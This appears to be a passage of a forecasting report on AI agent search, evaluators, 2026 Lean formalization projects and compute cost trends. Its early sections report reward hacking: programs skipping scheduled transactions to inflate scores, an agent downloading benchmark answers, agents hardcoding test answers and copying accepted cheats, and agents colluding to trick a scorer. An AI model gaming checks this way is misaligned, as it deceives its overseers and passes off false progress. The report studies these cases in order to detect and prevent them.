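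Noise can also change which search method seems better. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an evolutionary method's best score was 0.707, compared with 0.610 for random search. The team then rescored three finalists from each method under new random conditions. The scores of all three evolutionary finalists fell and those of all three random-search finalists rose, which put random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. The optimizer's curse would explain the falls but not the rises, so the new conditions may also have favoured different candidates.

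### A scheduler that skipped almost everything

A flaw in the evaluator's rules is more dangerous than noise, because repeating the evaluation gives the same wrong score. Oved and colleagues found one while testing how to divide a search between separate starts and steps. One of their tasks was to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions each and gave a score of

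1,000,000 / (1 + total running time)

It checked that the schedule didn't repeat any transaction, but not that it included all 100. A program could therefore improve its score by leaving some out.

| Method | Best score from 40 starts | Running time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

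AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, yet it scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. EvoX came last, although it was the only method whose best program scheduled all 100.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 starts found this exploit. A study with one start would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and a study with three starts about 15%. So an evaluator can look sound in a small pilot even when a larger search would find a way to exploit it.

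The exploit probably also distorted the comparison of single starts. AdaEvolve had the highest average of the three, at 4,766. But if both exploiting programs scored about 21,277, its other 38 starts averaged only about 3,900, which would put it last, behind EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229.

AdaEvolve's score is high enough to raise suspicion. OpenEvolve's program is harder to catch because it skipped about 45 transactions in just one workload and scored only 13% higher than EvoX's. A check that every transaction appears in the schedule would have rejected both programs.

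### Fixed hidden scores in AIRA2

In many earlier systems for machine-learning research, the agents split the data and calculated their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 this way to compare self-scoring with the fixed, hidden scoring described earlier.

With self-reported scores, AIRA2's average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days on eight GPUs added nothing. The team puts the benefit of fixed hidden scores at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though the average ranks it lists with and without them differ by slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7 points.

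Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, in which candidates adapt to the particular examples used to score them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise was the main cause. An agent that splits the data differently each time will sometimes get an easy set of test examples, and a bug in its scoring code can produce a perfect score. When either happens, the search builds on the wrong candidate.

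To test this explanation, the team compared two ways of choosing the final candidate, by its score on the examples used during the search and on examples kept aside. If the candidates had overfitted, the first method should have done clearly worse as the search went on. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and both kept improving. This is good evidence against serious overfitting within 72 hours, though the team warns that it could appear in longer searches. Because fixing the data, hiding the answers and taking the scoring away from the agents all happened together, the team can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from each.

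Hidden scores also don't protect a test whose answers are public. On a second benchmark with 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. When the team read the code, it found problems with five of those results. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table from them, which gave it a perfect score; the previous best was 0.78. The other six successes, including four on predicting the properties of molecules, had no such problems.

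### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share results can also spread ways to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one test with a wrong expected answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into the code.

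Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

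These rates wouldn't apply to every search. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. The task was also extreme because no program could pass without cheating, whereas most evaluators accept correct work. Still, an evolutionary search could spread an exploit in a similar way, because many later programs can be based on one that cheats successfully. Separate starts limit the damage, which may be why the one-transaction schedule appeared in only two of AdaEvolve's 40.

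Clearing an agent's history may also reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Agents may also study the evaluator. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents in a test had worked together to trick its scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

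### Signs of false progress and ways to prevent it

Several patterns in a search's results should lead a forecaster to look more closely.

| Sign | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A score far above all earlier ones | The candidate skips part of the task | Read the candidate and compare the score with any known limit |
| A lead that shrinks when the evaluator runs again | Luck | Average several new evaluations |
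| Search scores that rise while hidden test scores stay flat | Overfitting or an exploit | Use only the hidden scores in the forecast |
| A gain that disappears on new or larger problems | The candidate suits only the original test cases | Test on problems created after the search |
| Many agents switching to the same odd method | A shared exploit | Find the first candidate that used it |

A sudden jump in score can come from a real improvement rather than cheating. On the gravitational-wave task described earlier, a real correction added about seven points within an hour. Checking a jump by reading the code takes a person some time, but only a few candidates in a search produce large jumps.

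A hidden final test can remove most false passes. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, a second test that keeps every real solution and rejects 99% of the false passes raises the share of passing solutions that are real from one in eleven to ten in eleven. This works only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. A second set of workloads wouldn't have exposed the scheduling exploit without a check for missing transactions. The search must also never receive the hidden scores, or it will start to select solutions that score well on the hidden test.

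When agents share results, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the shared cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already recorded as accepted.

Repeated scoring can require few extra evaluations if it covers only the finalists. In the earlier search with 9,136 evaluations, testing the best 20 candidates 16 more times each would add 320, or about 3.5%. The forecaster should use only the new scores, since the original ones include the luck that made these candidates finalists. If the finalists are close, the winner's new score will still tend to be slightly too high, and a last evaluation on unused examples avoids this. Hu and Tang tested a similar audit, scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused items. It used a tenth of the search's budget and cut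 the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit removed the bias, but the remaining error was too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

When the evaluator only passes or fails candidates, a person can check a random sample of the accepted ones. If 5 out of 50 are real solutions, then about 10% of all accepted candidates are real, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The forecast should then count real solutions per hour instead of accepted candidates per hour.

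Using several measures of success can make an exploit harder to find. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for programs that solve logic problems and had language models write 42 ways of scoring the programs. Their system gave more weight to measures that agreed with the others. This weighting can still fail if most of the measures share a mistake. A single measure chosen by experts did better in one run and worse in another. Stronger evidence comes from testing the leading program on new problems. On problems with 2,560 variables, it needed less than a thirty-eighth as many steps as the tuned baseline, so the improvement was not limited to the problems used in the search.

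### What a proof checker leaves open

Formal proof gives the strongest protection against false passes. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false passes, so a search can make millions of attempts without making an accepted proof less likely to be valid.

The main remaining risk is a wrong formal statement. Suppose someone wants a sorting program that is proven correct, but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and can be validly proven to meet it. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, much as the scheduling evaluator should have required all 100 transactions.

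Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so the proof is easy and worthless. Lean also has conventions that can surprise a mathematician, such as that dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers. A careless translation into Lean can therefore make a hard problem easy or a true statement false. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to check the formal statement for these errors.

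Before the search for a proof starts, people can test a statement by trying small cases, finding an example that meets all its conditions, and asking the model to prove the opposite. They also need to check which axioms the finished proof uses, since an extra axiom could assume the result. For a fixed theorem, this work doesn't grow with the number of attempts, because every attempt is at the same statement. If the model writes the statements too, someone has to check each new one, and human reading time may come to limit the pace.

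Even a correct proof of the right statement covers only what the statement mentions. A proof that a program gives correct answers doesn't show that the program runs fast enough to use, and a proof of a theorem doesn't show that the theorem is new or important.

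## Comparing the estimate with results from 2026

Most of the mathematics projects that AI companies announced in 2026 used Lean as the evaluator. Lean checks proofs very reliably, so these projects are a good way to test a forecast. A forecaster can use the four inputs to estimate how long a project should have taken, then compare the estimate with the recorded time. But companies often leave out the cost or the number of agents, and they announce far more successes than failures.

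### Fermat's Last Theorem, formalized twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in Lean, including the small steps that a human reader would fill in. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens of output.

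Memory limited the first attempts. The agents made some progress, but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps all the statements in a shared graph that shows which statements depend on which. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. One researcher occasionally set priorities, but people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

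Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a running count of proved theorems, which can be used to test a simple forecast. The agents proved about 2,100 theorems in the first two days. At that rate, the 29,511 theorems used in the finished proof would have taken 28 days. The count passed 10,000 on day 6, which still implied a total of almost 18 days, but the agents finished on day 11. Unlike in *EdgeBench*, where the curves flatten, progress sped up, perhaps because each proved theorem gave the agents more to build on. Even this simple forecast could only be made in hindsight, because nobody knew at the start how many theorems the proof would require.

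The agents also underestimated their pace. On the morning of day 5, they planned on one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as the first. No researcher directed them, but Anthropic gave them more help at the start: 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas (smaller supporting theorems) that the first team had already proved. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second. The text the agents read would cost extra.

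A forecast based on the number of agents would have been much too optimistic for the second run. If "dozens" means about 50, the new team was 20 times as large, so the forecast would have been about 13 hours, or less than five if the team needed only a third as many tokens. But the team's output only tripled, from about 6,300 tokens a second to 19,400.

At 68 tokens a second, the speed given earlier for Claude Fable 5, it would take 93 agents writing nonstop to produce the first run's output and 285 to produce the second's. The first team was therefore probably writing almost all the time, while most of the second team was reading, running Lean or waiting for results. More agents would have helped the first team much more than the second.

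Hardware was a limit too. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, which shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

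People seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and they gave the agents a blueprint of the proof at the start. Most of the mistakes in the published proof were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were more significant, and one of those required a different route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

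Scaling up the Fermat result by page count would have given a very inaccurate forecast. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long and took 11 days to formalize, so at that rate 15,000 pages would take about three and a half years. Page counts fail here because Wiles relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics that nobody had formalized, and the agents had to formalize much of it themselves.

Page count is a better guide for sources that include most of their own background. The classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean per page. The Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry, took about 2,100, based on the totals in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026). At the first Fermat team's pace of 1.2 million lines a day, the classification's 43.1 million lines would have taken 36 days, which is at least the right order of magnitude. But the number of lines isn't fixed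 either, since the second Fermat proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

### Projects that found something new

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that several agents developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. People mainly managed the project and checked the computations.

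The model also needed prompts that encouraged it to attempt the task. Anthropic published some of the prompts from its cryptography work, and Willison (2026) quotes one that includes the statement that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Researchers who ran a small pilot without that encouragement might have concluded that the task was out of reach.

OpenAI ran a much larger search on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its agents found that the equations can break down, which settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours and that formal verification took 17 hours. Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026) puts the output at 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second per agent, twice the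 rate of the second Fermat team, possibly because agents trying different approaches spend less time waiting for one another.

OpenAI disclosed much less about two results from October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. It also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the local smoothing proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day. These dates show how long the formalization took, but not how long OpenAI spent searching for the proof.

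In an example from outside mathematics, 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to need years to do this for one game. The task suits search and does well on most of the five tests because a program can compare the rebuilt version with the original.

The table brings the projects together. The limiting inputs are judgements based on the details above, and the Fermat costs cover output tokens only.

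| Project | Evaluator | Agents | Time | Cost | Human direction | Likely limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | Lean | Dozens | 11 days | About $240,000 | One researcher set priorities | Memory at first, then width |
| Fermat, second run | Lean | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About $80,000 | None during the run | Depth or evaluation throughput |
| Finite simple groups | Lean | Dozens | 24 days | Not disclosed | Staff directed the agents | Unclear |
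| HAWK | Computations, partly checked by people | Several | 60 hours | About $100,000 | Project management and encouragement | Model strength |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean, after the search | 10,000 | 88 hours, then 17 for verification | $2.7 million (outside estimate) | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |
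| Local smoothing | Lean | Not disclosed | One day for the Lean version, search not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| Game source code | Comparison with the original | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Hobbyists ran the projects | Unclear |

### Formalizing a known proof and finding a new one

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but everything about what formalization can now do. The distinction matters for forecasting because agents working from a known proof can divide it into statements that are almost certainly true and get steady partial credit as they prove them.

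A search for a new proof usually has neither advantage. The agents may spend days on an approach that can't work, and Lean can't measure how close an unfinished idea is to succeeding. The earlier formula for agents that share results assumes a fixed series of improvements, each confirmed by an evaluator. Formalization fits that description well, but for an open problem, nobody knows how many steps remain or whether the current approach leads to a proof.

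Finding a proof doesn't always take more computing than formalizing it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates an average cost of $110 for solving an open problem, based on nine successes, and $940 for formalizing a solution, based on 49. These estimates are very uncertain because AI companies publish little of the necessary data. The $110 average also leaves out Navier–Stokes, which Binder puts at $2.7 million, about 25,000 times as much. The cost of formalizing varied too, by a factor of 800, but a forecaster can partly predict it from the length and background of the known proof.

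Many projects involve both kinds of work. Axiom's team had to find new arguments where the published ones failed. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs while working on new results, which gives the search for a new proof some of the partial credit it would otherwise lack. Both kinds of work can also finish at the same time. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November and published 17 million lines of Lean the same day.

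### Why announced times are too short

The 60 hours for HAWK and the 88 for Navier–Stokes come from searches that succeeded. Companies rarely announce how long they spent on problems they failed to solve. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company tried other major problems without success, but his remark doesn't include the number of attempts or hours.

Leaving out failures can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a search has the same chance of success in every hour and would take 1,000 hours on average, but the company gives up after 100. About 9.5% of its searches succeed, and the successful ones take 49 hours on average. Someone who saw only those would underestimate the average time by a factor of 20. Dividing all the hours spent, including those on failures, by the number of successes corrects this. The company spends about 95 hours per problem on average,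 and 95 divided by 0.095 gives the true average of 1,000 hours.

Even when a project succeeds, the time given for it may not include earlier failed attempts. The 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem begin when the agents started work on Prove2Me, after the earlier attempts had failed. Those attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

### Reported failure rates

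OpenAI released hundreds of math results in October and, unusually, disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate is about 9.3%. The rate for complete solutions is lower because some results only make substantial progress on a problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

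OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all the results, which counts against Emerald Book's argument that the 91% failure rate shows AI to be a brute-force guessing machine. A more serious problem is that, according to Emerald Book, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later because of a sign error. A complete Lean proof of the right statement would have caught the error, so a forecaster should count only results that have passed such a check.

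Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* avoids some of the selection problem by fixing its list of problems in advance and keeping unsolved ones on it, so failures remain visible. According to Epoch AI, mathematicians suggest problems from their own research, rate how important a solution would be and estimate how many people have seriously tried to find one. A commenter on Understanding AI wrote earlier in the year that AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. That is 6%, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The same commenter guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried by then.

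Binder's list gives a much higher rate. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. In about six months, AI systems and people using them resolved 95 of the top 300, or 32%. That includes 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. He notes that some of the proofs may be flawed.

The rates differ partly because OpenAI's comes from one model and one set of problems, while Binder's counts a success by any company at any time during the six months. Four independent attempts, each with a 9.3% chance of success, would solve about 32% of problems, so the two figures are compatible. The FrontierMath count is also older than the others, and models improved quickly during the year.

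### Adding failures to the estimate

If a successful search costs s, a failed one costs f, and a share p of searches succeed, the cost per success is

s + f × (1 − p) / p

At OpenAI's success rate of 9.3%, there are almost ten failures for every success. If successes and failures both cost $110, Binder's average, each solved problem costs about $1,180. Failures may well cost more, because a successful search can stop early while a failed one uses its whole budget. If they cost three times as much as successes, the figure rises to about $3,330. This is only an illustration, since Binder's nine problems may not be typical of OpenAI's 4,000.

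Failed attempts raise the cost of expensive searches in the same proportion. If HAWK's $100,000 were typical of an attempt to break such a scheme and half of the attempts succeeded, each success would cost $200,000. At FrontierMath's 6% success rate, each would cost about $1.7 million. Nobody has published a failure rate for cryptography, so the cost of the next successful attack could fall outside this range.

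The correction is probably smaller for formalization, because a correct proof already exists and the agents can measure their progress towards it. After a few days of work on such a project, a forecaster can reasonably predict a finishing date, allowing extra time for false starts and errors in the published proof. For an open problem, the forecast should be a probability of success within a given budget. The probability might be about 9% for a first attempt at a problem like the ones OpenAI tried. A second attempt by the same model would probably have a lower chance of success, because many of the easier problems would already have been solved.

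## Projecting the inputs forward

The estimated 9% chance of solving an open problem applies to the models and prices of autumn 2026. Forecasting the chance for 2028 requires projecting each input separately, because the inputs change at very different rates and a slow one can come to limit progress.

Projections usually start with the total amount of computing. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. That rate will probably fall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that newly added capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will gradually fall towards 2.5 times a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull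 between chip generations.

### Why operations per second mislead

These figures count arithmetic operations per second, which is a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run. The chips first process all the prompt's tokens at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's weights and the attempt's cache from memory, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

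Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates whether arithmetic or data movement limits the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 100 requests in progress, reading the prompts takes about 0.1 seconds of arithmetic, while writing the answers takes about 0.9 seconds of moving data. If the chips run the two stages at the same time, arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 simultaneous requests.

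Agents depend even more on memory. In *AA-AgentPerf*, Artificial Analysis' hardware benchmark that replays real coding sessions, an agent's context grows with every turn. The server caches the earlier turns, so only the new tokens go through the first stage. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a similar benchmark with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which more than 95% of the input comes from the cache.

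How a company connects its chips matters too. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a measurement by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which one type of chip produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Both systems ran the same model, and each chip's arithmetic speed was the same.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Using the index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A forecast based on arithmetic alone would have underestimated the year's growth in capacity for agent work by a factor of about 1.8.

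### Trends for the other inputs

The most useful measure of price is the cost of a fixed level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates this cost from five benchmarks. The table shows it alongside the main hardware trends.

| Input | Change | Period | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | Up 3.3 times a year | Since 2022 | Epoch AI | New additions are growing more slowly |
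| Capacity for agent work | Up 4.6 times | One year, published November 2026 | Li | Only one year of data |
| Cost of a fixed ability | Down 13 times a year | Since 2023 | Roodman | Other methods give very different rates |
| Tokens processed worldwide | Up about 10 times a year | Published May 2026 | Epoch AI | Mixes more attempts with longer ones |
| Memory bandwidth | Up 4.1 times a year | Published May 2026 | Epoch AI | Nvidia's accounts combine chips with different memory |
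| Power of leading AI supercomputers | Up 2 times a year | 2019 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Some developers have grown faster |
| Computing per dollar of hardware | Up about 1.5 times a year | 2016 to 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI | An average over two very different chips |

The last row spreads a 37-fold improvement, from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, over nine years.

The speed of a single attempt is harder to project. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each chip generation, but memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, hasn't improved. Specialised software has reached 500 tokens a second for one user on a single server, but Epoch AI checked several commercial services in May and found that they ran leading models at only about 30 to 60. Providers seem to use most of their new capacity to serve more users at ordinary speeds,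 so the number of parallel attempts people can afford will probably grow faster than the number of steps each attempt can take in a given time.

Even less evidence is available for ordinary processors, which run many evaluators. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI compute fuels AMD cloud infrastructure gains* (2026) links AMD's expansion in server processors to demand from agents. But in October, Roach (2026) was still making a first attempt to measure what such processors can do for agents, in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*. A project that depends on these processors would do better to time its own evaluator and ask suppliers for prices.

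### A projection over two years

Suppose that evaluation takes 20% of a search's budget today and proposals take the other 80%. The total budget and the cost of an evaluation stay the same, while proposals become F times cheaper. Using the earlier formula for a shared budget, the number of candidates the search can test grows by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/F)

If the cost of a proposal halves every six months, F is 16 after two years. A candidate that used to cost $1 still costs 20 cents to evaluate but only 5 cents to propose. The search can therefore test 4 times as many candidates on the same budget, rather than 16 times as many, and evaluation takes 80% of that budget. Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law.

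The six-month halving time is an assumption, and Roodman's result suggests a shorter one. The lowest cost of reaching a given score in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% each quarter, or by half roughly every three months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* finds an even faster decline, with a given level of ability costing about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

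Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. The study combines posted prices for 3,208 models with their benchmark scores. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. They fell by only 0.10 log points, or about 10%, under the method statistical agencies use for software, which tracks each model's price separately.

The table applies each rate to the same search. The results are illustrations, not findings of the studies.

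| Assumed fall in proposal cost | Proposals cheaper after two years | Evaluation's share of the budget | Increase in candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro, 30 times a year | 900 times | 99.6% | 5.0 times |
| Roodman, 13 times a year | 169 times | 98% | 4.9 times |
| Halving every six months | 16 times | 80% | 4.0 times |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 4.3 times | 52% | 2.6 times |
| Zhu, same model over time | 1.2 times | 23% | 1.2 times |

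The three fastest rates give similar results because evaluation would still cost money even if proposals were free, which caps the increase at five times. The rates differ more in when evaluation becomes the larger cost, which happens after about six and a half months at Roodman's rate, a year with six-month halving, and 23 months at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate.

The assumption that evaluation costs stay fixed matters more than the choice between the fast estimates. If the evaluator runs on GPUs and its cost falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, in line with the hardware trend, Roodman's rate allows about 11 times as many candidates after two years, rather than 4.9 times as many. An evaluator that needs a technician or a chemical reagent may not get cheaper at all.

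The forecaster still has to estimate how much progress the extra candidates would produce. On the curve fitted earlier to Opus 4.8's scores, four times as much search would raise the 12-hour score from 51.3 to about 54.0, if extra candidates help as much as extra time. A stronger model could raise the score by more.

### When stronger models use more tokens

The projection so far assumes that the search keeps using models of the same ability as they get cheaper each year. Many projects instead switch to stronger models, which often use more tokens per attempt. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. If a search's proposals followed that trend, it would test no more candidates two years from now than it does today, although the candidates might be better.

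Roodman and Zhu may both be right. Roodman tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which buyers get only if they switch models as cheaper ones appear. Zhu covers prices from 86 providers, including prices for models that few careful buyers would choose. The difference also appears in prices from a single month. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 had about the same general ability as GPT-5 had the previous August, and Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6's output tokens cost 7.5 times less than those of the newer GPT-5.5.

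Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the measured decline. The slow rate is therefore a serious possibility, but not a precise lower bound.

Proposing can become the limit again if a new model uses more tokens per attempt. In the search with six-month halving, a proposal costs 5 cents and an evaluation 20 cents after two years. If the team then switches to a model that uses eight times as many tokens per attempt at the same price per token, a proposal costs 40 cents and takes two-thirds of the budget. The search then tests only 1.7 times as many candidates as it did at the start, down from 4 times before the switch.

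Switching to the new model may still be worthwhile. Each candidate costs 2.4 times as much, so the switch saves money if the new model reaches the same score with less than about 42% as many candidates. Repeating the exchange-rate test with both models would show whether it does.

In this example, proposing costs more than evaluation once token use per attempt rises more than fourfold. If proposals became cheaper at Roodman's rate for two years, token use per attempt would have to rise 42-fold. Increases of roughly that size are conceivable, since AISI's cybersecurity tests have already compared token limits that differ by a factor of 20.

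There is little public data on how quickly tokens per attempt are growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth includes more attempts as well as longer ones. It also can't be a long-term trend, since a year at that pace would mean a 4,096-fold increase. The safest source is the project's own log of how many tokens an attempt uses with each new model.

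### Longer contexts and fewer attempts per chip

Longer attempts also use more memory. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 needs 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would need 35 GB. Kimi's limit is 256,000 tokens, so the last row below describes a hypothetical model with the same design. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory and the newer GB300 rack has 20.7 TB. The model's weights take up 0.5 TB of either.

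| Context per attempt | Attempts per GB200 chip | Attempts per GB300 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 640 | 1,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 40 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 5 | 8 |

Suppose a project moves from GB200 to GB300 chips and lengthens its contexts from 128,000 tokens to a million. Each chip can then run 8 attempts at once instead of 40, so the project needs five times as many chips to run the same number in parallel. The smaller cache designs described earlier could offset part of that increase.

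Fitting more attempts into memory can also slow each one down. The GB300 rack has about 54% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, 576 TB a second. When the memory is full, the system must read all of it to write one token for each attempt, which takes at least 23 milliseconds on the GB200 and 36 on the GB300. This limits each attempt to 43 tokens a second on the GB200 and 28 on the GB300, unless the system writes several tokens per reading, as many now do by using a small model to predict the next few tokens. Epoch AI found that real systems achieve only about 30% of the nominal bandwidth, so the practical limits are lower.

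Dividing the growth in bandwidth by the growth in context length gives a rough projection of the growth in how many long attempts the world's chips can run. With bandwidth growing 4.1-fold a year, the chips could run about twice as many attempts each year as the year before if context length doubled each year and the speed and cache design stayed the same. If context length grew more than 4.1-fold a year, the number of attempts would fall.

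Context length already makes a large difference to total output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Making the input 16 times longer therefore cuts output by a factor of 40. The drop would be smaller for agents, because the estimate treats every request as new and so leaves out the computation saved by reusing the cache.

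### One project and the whole industry

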